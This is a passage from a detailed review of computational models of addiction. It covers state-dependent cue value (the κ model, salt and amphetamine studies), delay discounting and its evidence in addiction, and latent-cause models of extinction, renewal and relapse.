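Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after being active, in 21 other rats divided among four conditions. In sodium-deficient rats that saw the salt lever, Fos was 1,700% higher in one part of the nucleus accumbens than in rats in a normal state, and more than 450% higher in the midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons. Sodium deficiency alone produced smaller increases in fewer areas. The groups were small, and Fos does not show whether the active neurons released dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* provides more direct evidence that rats' dopamine neurons respond differently to salt depending on their need for it. Their activity fell below baseline when the rats tasted salt in a normal state, but rose sharply when they tasted it after sodium depletion. The rats were responding to salt itself, so this does not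 establish that dopamine neurons respond to the cue in the same way.

### The κ model

Zhang and colleagues keep the stored value but add a factor, κ (kappa), which represents the current state of the body and brain. κ acts when the animal meets a cue again. In its multiplicative form, the model gives the cue's pull, W, as

W = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to expect directly after the cue, and γV(s′) is the discounted stored value of whatever comes later. When κ = 1, the animal's state is the same as during training and W equals the ordinary stored value. Satiety lowers κ below 1, while appetite or sensitization raises it above 1.

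Suppose an early cue is followed by a late cue and then by sugar worth 10, and γ = 0.9. The late cue comes directly before the sugar, so its pull is 10κ. No reward comes directly after the early cue, so its pull is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for any κ. If a drug doubles κ from 1 to 2, the late cue's pull rises from 10 to 20 and the early cue's stays at 9. Economists use an equation of the same form, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, to describe people who give extra weight to immediate rewards.

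Multiplication cannot turn a repulsive cue into an attractive one, because κ is always positive. With κ = 5, the salt lever's value would go from −1.3 to −6.5. For such reversals, Zhang and colleagues use an additive form:

W = r + log κ + γV(s′)

The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so the salt lever's pull becomes −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, and the rat approaches. Making κ negative in the multiplicative form would also reverse the sign, but it would reverse the order of preference too. If weak salt was worth −0.5 and strong salt −1.3, multiplying both by −1 would make strong salt better. Adding 1.61 instead gives 1.11 and 0.31, so weak salt remains better.

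Zhang and colleagues choose between the two forms according to whether the cue's value changes sign. The model therefore describes a reversal once it has happened, but does not predict which states will cause one. κ must also be specific to one kind of reward, because the rats continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing. If log κ applied to every cue, that lever's value would have risen from 0 to 1.61, making it more attractive than the salt lever.

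### Amphetamine and the cue nearest the reward

The link to addiction depends more on experiments with amphetamine, a drug that stimulates dopamine release. Zhang and colleagues describe rats that learned a sequence of an early cue, a late cue and then sugar. Some of the rats later received repeated large doses of amphetamine, then went a month without it so that sensitization could develop. The researchers then recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens.

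In untreated rats, these neurons responded most to the early cue, which carries the most new information about the coming sugar. Sensitization and a dose of amphetamine just before the test each shifted the response towards the late cue, and together they shifted it further. The change appeared the first time the rats met the late cue in the new state, and the response to the sugar itself did not change. These results match the example in which κ doubles.

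Behaviour changed similarly. Rats that received amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens pressed a lever for sugar more vigorously while a sugar cue was present. The extra pressing stopped when the cue ended after about 30 seconds, even though the amphetamine was still active. If the drug had made the rats value sugar more in general, the extra pressing should have continued after the cue ended. The result is also consistent with cravings that begin with an advertisement or a familiar street.

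But the neural evidence depends on the assumption that the rats "want" the late cue most. They poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during that cue, which supports the assumption. The salt experiments cannot separate "wanting" from "liking", because sodium deficiency increases both. Salt may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* notes that no other food is known to switch between punishment and reward according to the body's needs. The reversal therefore shows how powerful a change of state can be, but the amphetamine results are a better guide to what drugs do.

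### Could a planner do the same?

Berridge later proposed another explanation with Peter Dayan, one of the main developers of the model-based account of choice. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that the salt result requires a form of model-based evaluation. Pavlovian learning is learning that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. Most modellers had assumed that such predictions were purely stored values.

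Dayan and Berridge argue that to apply the right κ, the brain must know that the lever predicts salt, whereas a stored value records only that something bad followed. The brain must also separate the immediate reward, r, from everything that comes later, and know which state comes next. Together, this information makes up a model of the environment. With such a model, the brain could predict saltiness from the lever and then evaluate it according to its present need. They therefore see κ as a useful description of the change in value, but not an explanation of how the brain produces it.

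They treat the κ equation as a compromise in which the animal looks one step ahead and uses stored values for the rest, much like Simon and Daw's planner. A full planner would recalculate every step, and the sugar example shows where the two would differ.

| κ | Early cue, κ model | Early cue, full planner | Late cue, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 18 | 20 |

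If amphetamine doubled the value of sugar, a planner that searched all the way to the reward would value both cues twice as much. In recordings from the ventral pallidum, amphetamine shifted neural activity towards the late cue, which fits the shorter search better.

The salt result is also hard to explain with a standard planner. The rats remembered intense salt only as unpleasant, so a search through remembered outcomes would have given them no reason to approach the cue. In some experiments, including Hutcheson and colleagues' heroin experiment, rats worked harder for an outcome in a new state only after experiencing it in that state. Dayan and Berridge suggest that evolution may have built some revaluations into the system that responds to cues, while the system that plans actions has to learn them. They cite an experiment in which rats without a cerebral cortex still changed their responses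 to learned salt cues when they needed sodium. This ability therefore does not depend on the prefrontal cortex, which researchers usually associate with planning.

Daw, Niv and Dayan suggest another possibility, that planning gives the new value but with less certainty in an unfamiliar state, so stored values control the action until the animal tastes the outcome. Predictions from a cue might be less uncertain, because the animal does not also have to work out what its action will achieve.

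*Reward Bases*, a more recent model, is simpler and also reproduces the salt result. It stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights these values according to the body's state. A rat could then revalue the salt lever at once without searching through future events, provided it had learned separate predictions for salt and sugar. The salt result therefore rules out a single stored value for each cue but does not establish that rats plan.

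### Craving and willingness to pay

In *The computational form of craving is a selective multiplication of economic value*, Konova, Louie and Glimcher (2018) tested how craving affects the value people place on food. They exposed participants to cues for a particular food to produce a state like craving, and measured how much the participants valued foods at that moment. According to Medical Xpress (2018), people became willing to pay more for the food they craved, especially if it was high in calories, fat or sugar. The increase was disproportionately large for bigger portions.

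The portion sizes help show whether craving adds to value or multiplies it. Suppose someone would normally pay $1 for a small portion and $3 for a large one. If craving added 50 cents to the value of each portion, they would pay $1.50 and $3.50, but if it multiplied the value by 1.5, they would pay $1.50 and $4.50. Konova and colleagues concluded that craving multiplies value, as κ does in the multiplicative form of Zhang's model.

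This does not show that incentive salience caused the change. A price is partly a considered judgement, which Berridge and Robinson distinguish from cue-triggered "wanting". Hogarth could argue that the prices changed because the food had a higher expected value for someone who craved it.

### Craving and learning

Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep motivation separate from learning. In their model, κ changes how strongly a cue motivates behavior when it is encountered, but does not change the cue's stored value. *A generalizable computational mechanism underlying the interaction between momentary craving and decision-making* (Kulkarni, Berner and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence that craving may also affect learning.

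The participants were 68 alcohol drinkers and 64 cannabis users, all moderate to heavy users recruited online. The experiment had two parts of 60 trials each, and in every trial participants chose between two slot machines. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the better machine changed several times. A win produced a picture of a coin in one part and a picture of the participant's preferred type of drink or cannabis in the other. Participants rated their craving about every three trials. They chose the better machine about 70% of the time in both parts, but reported more craving when playing for drug pictures.

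The researchers compared several ways in which craving might affect choice. For drug pictures, the best model let craving alter the learning rate:

αₜ = α + φ × cravingₜ

The subscript t marks the trial, and φ sets the strength and direction of the effect. φ averaged 0.21 in drinkers, who learned faster from alcohol pictures when their craving was high (p = 0.034). In cannabis users it averaged −1.00, so craving slowed their learning (p < 0.001).

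The effect of learning on craving also differed between the groups. Kulkarni and colleagues modelled craving as a baseline plus the fading effects of recent expected values and prediction errors. Both raised craving in drinkers playing for alcohol pictures, with average weights of 0.17 for expected value and 0.66 for prediction error. Neither weight differed reliably from zero in cannabis users, although the model with both terms still fitted their ratings best. Drinkers, but not cannabis users, could therefore enter a loop in which an unexpected alcohol cue raises craving, which then increases how much they learn from the next cue.

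For coins, the best model multiplied the reward by craving instead of changing the learning rate. This result is hard to reconcile with a κ that is specific to one kind of reward, because craving for alcohol or cannabis seemed to change the value of money. In the model's equation, the perceived reward is r × φ × craving, so φ would have to be positive for anyone who preferred winning coins to not winning them. The positive φ that Kulkarni and colleagues report in both groups is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that craving made coins seem more rewarding. The better evidence is that this model fitted the choices more closely than the other models did.

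In drinkers, the fitted parameters predicted the severity of alcohol use better than age, income and other demographics, and the predictions correlated with actual severity at r = 0.55. In cannabis users, demographics predicted severity better. The participants did not have confirmed diagnoses, and they won pictures rather than drugs. The experimenters also measured craving but did not manipulate it, so another factor that varied from trial to trial, such as attention, could have affected both craving and learning.

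## Delay discounting and impulsive choice

Most of the accounts so far explain addiction by what makes a drug too attractive. Addiction may also arise when the drug's later harms are given too little weight. In the earlier example of an evening's drinking, relief was worth 4 and the expected trouble the next day was worth −6, so an accurate planner stayed sober. If the same planner discounted next-day outcomes by more than a third, it would drink, even without distress, a false belief or an abnormal dopamine signal.

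Delay discounting is the decline in a reward's present value as the wait for it grows. Psychologists count steep discounting as one kind of impulsivity. Another kind, motor impulsivity, is difficulty holding back a movement, and it predicts compulsive cocaine use in rats.

### Two discount curves

The discount factor γ in temporal-difference learning produces an exponential curve. A reward of size A after a delay of D has a present value of

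V = A·γᴰ

so each extra day takes off the same fraction. The choices of people and other animals usually fit a hyperbolic curve better:

V = A / (1 + kD)

The discount rate, k, sets how steep the curve is. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k, which is 10 days if k is 0.1 per day. The next halving takes twice as long. To estimate k, researchers offer a choice between a delayed reward, such as $1,000, and a smaller sum now, and adjust the smaller sum until the person is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between $500 now and $1,000 in 100 days has a k of 0.01 per day.

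Suppose a person can have 50 now or 100 in 30 days. With k = 0.01, the later reward is worth 100/1.3, or about 77, so the person waits. With k = 0.1, it is worth 100/4 = 25, so the person takes the 50. If both rewards are delayed by another 60 days, the person with k = 0.1 values the smaller one at 50/7, or about 7, and the larger at 100/10 = 10, and so now prefers to wait. The table compares this person with an exponential discounter who also takes the 50 when it is available immediately.

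| Days until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1: value of 50 / value of 100 | Exponential, γ = 0.9548: value of 50 / value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 7.1 / 10.0 | 3.1 / 1.6 |
| 20 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 19.8 / 9.9 |
| 10 | 25.0 / 20.0 | 31.5 / 15.7 |
| 0 | 50.0 / 25.0 | 50.0 / 25.0 |

The exponential discounter never changes preference, because each passing day multiplies the values of both rewards by the same factor. The hyperbolic discounter prefers to wait for the larger, later reward until 20 days before the smaller one is due, then switches to the smaller one.

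Mazur devised a test that can distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting. The experimenter fixes the delay to the smaller reward and finds the delay to the larger reward at which the animal chooses both equally often. Adding a day to the smaller reward's delay adds one day to the larger reward's delay if discounting is exponential, but two days if it is hyperbolic and the rewards are 50 and 100 units. This is because, under hyperbolic discounting, the slope of the larger reward's delay against the smaller reward's delay equals the ratio of the larger reward to the smaller.

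### Ainslie's account of relapse

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained failures of self-control as preference reversals. *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) applies the idea to people who wake up each day vowing never to use a drug again, then use it when they get the chance. From a distance, they value health or a job more than the drug. As the drug gets close, its value rises faster than the value of health or the job and overtakes it. Once the opportunity has passed, the next dose is far away again and the resolution returns.

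Hogarth attributes the same vacillation to distress, which temporarily raises the drug's expected value. Ainslie's account requires only the passage of time, so someone could break a resolution when the drug becomes available even if they are not distressed. Ainslie's account also explains why people restrict their own future choices. For example, someone who prefers to abstain in the morning can take disulfiram, a medicine that causes illness after drinking, to make a drink that evening less attractive. An exponential discounter with stable preferences would have no such reason to take it.

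Measured discount rates are a problem for this account because they are far too low to explain a vow that lasts only a day. In *Episodic Future Thinking as an Intervention for Alcohol Use Disorder* (Fontes, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), participants' typical k for money was about 0.007 per day. At that rate, a twelve-hour delay reduces a reward's value by about a third of one per cent. Suppose an evening drink is worth 50 and its alternative, feeling well at work 18 hours later, is worth 100. A person with a k of 2 per day would choose to abstain twelve hours ahead and then drink in the evening, but that k is nearly 300 times the participants' typical value. People do seem to discount drugs more steeply than money. *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases* reports this among users of cigarettes, heroin, cocaine and alcohol. It is unclear whether the difference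 is large enough to produce daily reversals.

### Hyperbolic curves from exponential learners

Temporal-difference learning suits exponential discounting because discounting by γ at each of three steps gives γ³. Repeating a one-step discount does not produce a hyperbola. With k = 1, a reward ten steps away should keep 1/11 of its value, or about 9%. An agent that applied the hyperbola to each step separately would instead discount exponentially, halving the value ten times and leaving about 0.1%.

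Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, avoid this problem by building one agent from many small learners. Each learner discounts exponentially with its own γ, and together they vote on what to do. If the discount factors are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average present value of a reward of 1 after a delay of D is

∫₀¹ γᴰ dγ = 1 / (D + 1)

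This is a hyperbola with k = 1. The curve flattens because impatient learners soon assign almost no value to a delayed reward, so nearly all the remaining value comes from patient ones. With two learners, at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the first step of delay removes 30% of the average value they assign, but the eleventh removes only about 10% of what is left.

The value of k depends on the mixture of learners. If the density of learners at each γ is (1/k) × γ^(1/k − 1), the same integration gives exactly 1/(1 + kD). At k = 0.1 most of the learners are patient. A larger share of impatient learners makes the whole agent discount more steeply, as happened in the simulations when the mixture was biased towards fast discounters. Steep discounting in addiction could therefore come from a change in which learners have most influence, even if every learner worked normally.

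The learners must keep separate values. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish had them share one set of values, the agent discounted hyperbolically over one long state but exponentially over a chain of short states with the same total duration. With separate values, it discounted hyperbolically over both. Brain-imaging studies give the idea some support, since they suggest that different parts of the striatum use different discount factors. But the model does not explain why drug use or a predisposition to addiction would change the mixture of discount factors. Dezfouli and colleagues' model does offer a mechanism for steeper discounting: as the basal reward level rises, delays reduce a reward's value more.

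### How much more steeply addicted people discount

MacKillop and colleagues combined 64 comparisons of monetary delay discounting between people with an addictive behaviour and controls. They measured the gap between group averages in standard deviations (d). Across all the comparisons d was small, at 0.15, but a few very large surveys that asked only one to three questions dominated this result. One of them compared daily drinkers with everyone who drank less often, which is a poor test of addiction. Without these surveys, d was 0.58 across 57 comparisons with 3,329 people. It was 0.61 in clinical groups and 0.45 in people with heavy use but not necessarily a disorder.

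The next table gives the clinical results by type of addiction. The last column adjusts for small studies that found no difference and may have gone unpublished.

| Clinical group | Comparisons | d | Adjusted d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulants | 6 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gambling | 6 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Opiates | 3 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Tobacco | 11 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Alcohol | 9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Cannabis | 1 | 0.20 | – |

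The differences between the types were not statistically significant. Across all 57 comparisons, the adjusted d was 0.43. If discount rates in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with an addiction would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

A newer analysis, *Substance related disorders are associated with impaired valuation of delayed gratification* (Kluwe-Schiavon, Viola and colleagues, 2020), left out nicotine and gambling and found a difference of 0.70, with a wide confidence interval of 0.19 to 1.22. It found no robust differences between drugs either. The effect was stronger in people who had started using early and in those who also had other psychiatric disorders.

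Addiction severity is only weakly related to discounting. *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues, 2017) reports an average correlation of 0.14 between discounting and measures of severity or amount of use, so discounting accounts for about 2% of the variation in these measures. The link was stronger for severity than for how much or how often people used, which fits the larger difference in clinical groups. Still, a k measured with money is a poor guide to how severe one person's addiction is.

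These studies measured delayed gains, although the harms of drug use are delayed losses. *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* (2025) measured both. Women with a substance use disorder did not differ significantly from controls in how steeply they discounted gains, but they discounted losses less steeply. The analysis seems to have treated thousands of observations as independent, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result for losses. If that result is correct, it would count against the idea that addicted people ignore all later harm.

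Evidence that delay discounting predicts treatment outcome is mixed. *Differential Contribution of Drug Classes to Impulsive* (2026), a review, concludes that impulsive decision-making consistently predicts relapse. For smoking, however, Syan, González-Roz and colleagues (2021) describe the association as inconsistent in *Delayed Reward Discounting as a Prognostic Factor for Smoking Cessation Treatment Outcome*. Results for gambling also conflict. In *Delay Discounting in Gambling Disorder*, Mena-Moreno, Testa and colleagues (2022) found that steeper discounting predicted dropout or relapse among 133 patients. *Reward-Related Decision-Making in Current and Past Disordered Gambling* describes another study of people seeking treatment, in which the way patients valued uncertain rewards predicted abstinence but delay discounting did not.

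### Cause or consequence

Steep discounting could lead people into drug use, or drug use could make their discounting steeper. People with gambling disorder also discount steeply, which suggests that drugs are not the whole explanation. *Impulsivity in Gambling Disorder and problem gambling* puts the difference at 0.66 standard deviations across 13 datasets, with signs of publication bias. However, many gamblers also smoke or drink, and MacKillop and colleagues point out that very few studies carefully measured all of their participants' addictions.

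Longitudinal studies show that steep discounting can precede substance use. High-school students who discount more steeply are more likely to smoke later. *Impulsive decision-making predicts the course of substance-related and addictive disorders* (2020) reports a 99% probability that steeper discounting predicted an increase in symptoms of substance use disorder a year later, but the effect was small.

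*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* (2025) combined four studies of young people and found that those with a family history of clinically relevant substance use discounted more steeply (d = 0.32). They could have inherited the tendency or acquired it in a less predictable home. Anokhin and colleagues found in a twin study that adolescent discounting is partly heritable, which makes inheritance plausible but does not show that the same genes affect drug use. Comparing identical twins of whom only one uses drugs would be more informative, because shared genes could not explain a difference in their discounting.

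Experiments on rats suggest that impulsive choice can both predict drug use and result from it. Rats with a stronger preference for immediate rewards are more likely to take cocaine and nicotine when given access. In 2007, Simon, Mendez and Setlow gave rats either cocaine or saline and later measured their choices. The rats that had received cocaine chose the smaller immediate reward more often.

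Cohort studies provide less evidence that substance use has a lasting effect on discounting in teenagers. According to *Longitudinal Associations Among Socioeconomic Status, Delay Discounting, and Substance Use in Adolescence* (2024), discounting stayed stable through the teenage years in two cohorts and declined in another. Many people start to drink and smoke at this age, so if ordinary use had a large effect, discounting should have increased. Heavy use could still have an effect that does not show up in these averages.

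Some of the steep discounting seen in addiction may also be temporary. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* concludes that withholding opioids from dependent people tends to make them discount more steeply, although other kinds of deprivation have no consistent effect. A person in withdrawal would then give less weight to the future just when abstinence is hardest. People who have stopped using drugs discount less steeply than current users, but this could be because patient people find it easier to stop.

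### Changing discounting to change drug use

If steep discounting maintains addiction, reducing it should reduce drug use. The main method researchers have tried is episodic future thinking, in which people vividly imagine positive events likely to happen to them. In *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, Chen, Wang and Fan (2026) conclude that this method can lower both discounting and substance use, but call for better evidence.

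Fontes and colleagues tested episodic future thinking in a randomised trial with 64 people who had alcohol use disorder and wanted to cut down but had no immediate plans for treatment. One group described events between a day and 25 years in the future. The control group described pleasant events from the previous two days in the same detail. For four weeks, everyone received two text messages a day reminding them of their own events.

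In the laboratory, the future-thinking group discounted less steeply than the control group when a description of an imagined event appeared above each choice. The groups did not differ when tested without the descriptions at the end of the four weeks and again a month later. The future-thinking group's reported drinking fell over the four weeks, while the control group's fell and then returned to its starting level. These patterns differed significantly, but the groups' average drinking did not differ significantly in any phase. The treatment also did not change how many drinks people said they would buy at various prices.

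The trial found no lasting change in discounting, so it does not establish that such a change reduced drinking. The text messages might have made people more patient for a short time, or helped by reminding them of reasons to drink less. *Episodic future thinking decreases cocaine consumption among individuals with cocaine use disorder* (Fontes, Tegge and colleagues, 2026), a pilot trial with 80 people, extended the method to cocaine and reports lower consumption.

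There is also little evidence that treatments not aimed at discounting reduce drug use by changing it. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* (2015) cites a study in which successful treatment brought fast discounting back to normal. But according to *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (2024), most treatments that cut drug use leave discounting of money unchanged, and in one exception the change did not predict abstinence. Vouchers for abstinence may work because they make part of the reward for abstaining arrive sooner, which would help even someone whose discount rate, k, stayed the same.

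### What k measures

Researchers have also reported steep discounting in obesity, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and schizophrenia, so it is not specific to addiction. Bailey, Romeu and Finn (2021), in *The problems with delay discounting*, argue that a measure with only modest links to so many problems cannot be the core process behind any of them. Stein, MacKillop and colleagues (2023), in *Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field*, reply that Bailey and colleagues read the evidence selectively and neglected the method's strengths.

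Warren Bickel, who co-wrote the reply, treats steep discounting as a "trans-disease process" that contributes to many disorders. On this view, it should appear in obesity as well as addiction. But a general preference for immediate rewards cannot explain why one person develops a problem with heroin and another with food. A model would also need to include other factors, such as what the person has access to or how strongly a particular drug affects them. Kluwe-Schiavon and colleagues found a stronger effect in people with other psychiatric disorders, which suggests that part of the difference between drug users and controls may come from those disorders.

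It is also uncertain whether k measures impatience. If someone believes that a promised payment has a fixed chance, h, of falling through each day, the payment is worth A × (1 − h)ᴰ to them, an exponential curve that comes entirely from distrust. If they instead consider every value of h between 0 and 1 equally likely, averaging (1 − h)ᴰ over those values gives the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + D), by the same integral that Kurth-Nelson and Redish's learners produce. A hyperbolic curve is therefore not enough to tell an impatient person from one who is unsure whether the experimenter will pay.

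Poverty can have a similar effect. If $50 today would prevent a $60 late fee on the rent, it is worth $110, which is more than $100 in a month. A researcher who saw only the choice would infer a k above 0.033, even if the person did not discount the future at all. People with addictions are often short of money and may have good reason to doubt promises, so some of their apparent impatience could be a sensible response to their circumstances. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants how likely they think they are to be paid and what they need the money for, and by guaranteeing the later payment.

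## Relapse as recognition of an old situation

Steep discounting can explain why a resolution fails once a drug is within reach, but not why someone who abstains for months in one place starts again within days of going home, even if the drug was equally easy to get in both places. One family of models explains such relapses by how people and animals divide their experience into situations.

### Seeking that returns after extinction

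To study relapse in animals, researchers use extinction, in which a cue or lever stops producing the reward it used to produce. In simple temporal-difference learning, extinction erases the value learned in training. With a learning rate of 0.1, an agent that valued a lever at 0.88 would value it at less than 0.01 after 50 unrewarded presses, and would have no record that the lever had ever worked.

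Animals evidently keep such a record, because extinguished responses can return without retraining. In renewal, the response returns when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. In reinstatement, it returns after the animal receives the reward again, for example as a single free dose of a drug. In spontaneous recovery, it returns simply because time has passed.

In the usual renewal experiment, a rat learns to work for a drug in one chamber, A, goes through extinction in a different chamber, B, and then returns to A. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats resumed seeking cocaine, heroin or alcohol on their return. Rats trained with heroin resumed even without a specific cue for the drug. In another experiment, researchers made alcohol available again, and rats that had gone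 through extinction responded more slowly at first but about as much overall as rats that had not.

Giving each chamber its own state would not fix temporal-difference learning. A rat would then have no reason to respond when it first entered chamber B, but rats do respond there until extinction stops them. Separate states also could not explain why responding returns in the same chamber after a delay.

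### An agent that splits situations

*Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (Redish, Jensen, Johnson and Kurth-Nelson, 2007) combines a temporal-difference learner with a second process that works out which state the agent is in. *Context, Learning, and Extinction* (Gershman, Blei and Niv, 2010) describes how this model works. Each observation includes the context, the cue, any immediate reward and the time since the last reward. The agent groups similar observations into one state and stores a typical example of it. If a new observation does not resemble any stored example closely enough, the agent creates a new state. It does this more readily after a run of negative prediction errors.

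Suppose an agent with a learning rate of 0.1 gets a reward of 1 for each of 20 presses in chamber A, then nothing for 50 presses in chamber B. The agent creates a new state after three missing rewards.

| Stage | Simple agent: value of pressing | Splitting agent: value in the training state | Splitting agent: value in the extinction state |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 20 rewarded presses in A | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |
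| After 3 unrewarded presses in B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| After 50 unrewarded presses in B | under 0.01 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Back in A | under 0.01 | 0.64 (in use) | 0 |

The first three disappointments lower the value of pressing in the training state, but the other 47 affect only the new state. When the agent returns to A, its observations match the training state again, and it presses because that is still worth 0.64 there.

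Gershman, Blei and Niv point out two results that this model gets wrong. First, rats also resume responding in a third chamber, C, that they have never seen, but a new state in the model starts with a value of zero. Second, an animal that has often met a cue without reward is slower to learn when the cue starts to predict reward, an effect called latent inhibition. The delay shrinks if the animal first meets the cue in a different place, which suggests that it treats the two phases as separate situations. But the prediction errors in the second phase are positive, and in the model only negative errors encourage a split. Redish and colleagues had noticed this problem themselves.

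### Inferring hidden causes

Gershman, Blei and Niv replaced the splitting rule with statistical inference. Their agent assumes that each trial has one latent cause, which determines how likely each context, cue and reward is. It does not know how many causes exist. Before it observes anything on the next trial, it assigns these probabilities:

P(old cause k) = Nₖ / (t + α)

P(new cause) = α / (t + α)

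Here t is the number of trials so far, Nₖ is the number of those trials the agent has assigned to cause k, and α sets how readily the agent expects a new cause. A cause that has often been active is therefore more likely to be active again. The main simulations used α = 0.1, so after 20 trials with a single cause, the prior probability of a new cause is 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%.

The agent then considers how likely the trial is under each cause. Suppose the first 20 trials all paired a cue with a drug in chamber A, and on the next trial the cue appears in chamber B without the drug. The agent starts with no expectations about any cause, as if it had already seen each possible event once under that cause. Under the old cause, the chance of no drug is therefore 1/22, the chance of being in B (one of three possible chambers) is 1/23, and the chance of the cue is 21/22. Under a new cause, the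 chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying the chances under each cause makes the trial about 44 times more likely under a new cause. But the old cause was 200 times more likely to begin with, so the probability of a new cause rises only to 18%.

Evidence for a second cause grows as unrewarded trials accumulate. If the agent compares only two explanations, that one cause produced every trial or that a second cause produced all the unrewarded ones, the probability of the second explanation rises to 42% after three unrewarded trials, 80% after five and over 99% after ten.

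The agent keeps a separate record of what tends to occur with each cause, so the unrewarded trials do not weaken the link between the first cause and the drug. The next table shows what the agent infers if it meets the cue again after 20 training trials in A and 50 extinction trials in B.

| Test chamber | Probability of the training cause | Probability of the extinction cause | Expected chance of the drug |
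|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 95% | 5% | 91% |
| B (extinction) | 2% | 98% | 4% |
| C (new) | 47% | 52% | 46% |

The agent expects the drug in A, hardly expects it in B and is unsure in C. Similarly, Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues report that rats trained with alcohol respond more when they return to the training chamber than when they enter a new one.

If α is zero, the agent can never infer a new cause, so it averages training and extinction together and shows no renewal. Gershman, Blei and Niv used this setting to simulate rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In one experiment, rats that had such damage before training showed less renewal, but two earlier experiments with other kinds of damage found normal renewal. Rats younger than about 22 days also show no renewal, possibly because their hippocampus is still immature.

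The 2010 model does not cover spontaneous recovery and has difficulty with extinction in the original chamber. In the comparison of two explanations, if the unrewarded trials take place in A, the probability of a second cause starts at 1% and then falls. *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* (Kennedy, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a later model by Cochran and Cisler that can split states in the same place when a prediction error is large. Its agent also assumes the most recent state still applies, but less strongly as time away increases. The training state eventually becomes as likely as the extinction state, and responding recovers. Reinstatement is easier to explain because a free dose is evidence that the old situation has returned.

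### Craving and relapse under latent causes

Pisupati and colleagues apply the idea of latent causes to addiction. A latent cause links cues to particular outcomes, so a drinker who enters a bar and infers that the old drinking situation has returned will expect alcohol specifically, not just some reward. Similar cues, such as a mood in which the person used to take the drug, can prompt the same inference. This could explain why many different things can trigger a craving for one specific drug.

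Latent causes may also protect good memories of a drug. If the drug becomes less enjoyable through tolerance, or its harms grow, a person may attribute the worse experiences to a new cause. The original cause then stays linked to the early, enjoyable doses, and the person could recall the first high as Bornstein and Pickard suggest. Someone who tends to see situations as entirely good or bad would be especially likely to separate experiences this way.

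Craving often falls just after a person uses a drug and then grows during abstinence, a pattern researchers call incubation. To show how this might happen, Pisupati and colleagues simulated an agent that first learns to take a rewarding drug. When the drug becomes less rewarding, the agent infers that it is in a new situation and abstains, but it does not expect that situation to last forever. If it assumes a 2% chance each day that the new situation will end, and receives no evidence either way, its estimate of the probability that the old situation has returned reaches 18% after 10 days and 45% after 30. As this probability rises, the agent expects more from the drug, until it takes the drug again and the cycle restarts.

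Craving can also fade over a longer period, because the agent comes to consider a cause less likely if it rarely infers it. The theory can therefore produce craving that grows, fades or comes and goes, depending on its settings, so incubation alone is weak evidence for it. Pisupati and colleagues used no data. They note that researchers measure craving in people by self-report, but in rodents by their responses for a drug they no longer receive.

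The theory also allows craving and relapse to occur separately, as they often do, because the latent cause that makes a person expect the drug may not be the one that leads them to take it.

### Evidence from drug-exposed animals and people

Renewal in rats trained with drugs shows that the original learning survives extinction, but not that rats infer latent causes. Mark Bouton had already explained renewal by proposing that extinction creates a second memory, tied to its context, that suppresses the first. Rats trained with sucrose also show renewal, so it is not specific to drugs. In one comparison, alcohol seeking stayed stable over repeated renewal tests while sucrose seeking tended to diminish. Latent causes can explain how an old value returns, but another part of the theory has to explain why a drug's value is so high or lasts so long.

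Rats also seem to link punishment to the place where it happened. In experiments that Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues review, rats learned to take alcohol or cocaine in one chamber and then received shocks for taking it in another. The shocks suppressed their drug taking, but the rats resumed it in the original chamber. A person who stops using drugs because of serious consequences in one setting might relapse in another for the same reason, even if they are not indifferent to punishment.

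Zong, Mueller and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on how drugs affect the recognition of situations in *Prior cocaine use disrupts identification of hidden states*. They trained rats to give themselves cocaine, then recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while the rats worked through sequences of odours that shared some positions. This region, behind the forehead, helps animals recognise when different-looking situations have the same underlying structure. In rats without cocaine experience, the neurons carried almost no information about which sequence the rat was in, because the difference did not matter for the task. *Cocaine disrupts hidden states in the brain* (Le and Keiflin, 2026) summarises the main finding as a disruption of how this region encodes abstract states.

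Damage to this region can make an animal's behaviour depend too much on superficial features of a situation, according to the 2026 journal version of *Prior cocaine use disrupts identification of hidden states*. If cocaine has a similar effect, a user might fail to apply what they learned in a clinic to a similar situation at home. This would add an impairment of inference to the theory of Pisupati and colleagues, in which relapse can happen even if inference works normally. But the recordings come from an odour task, not a test of relapse, so they do not establish that this disruption causes relapse.

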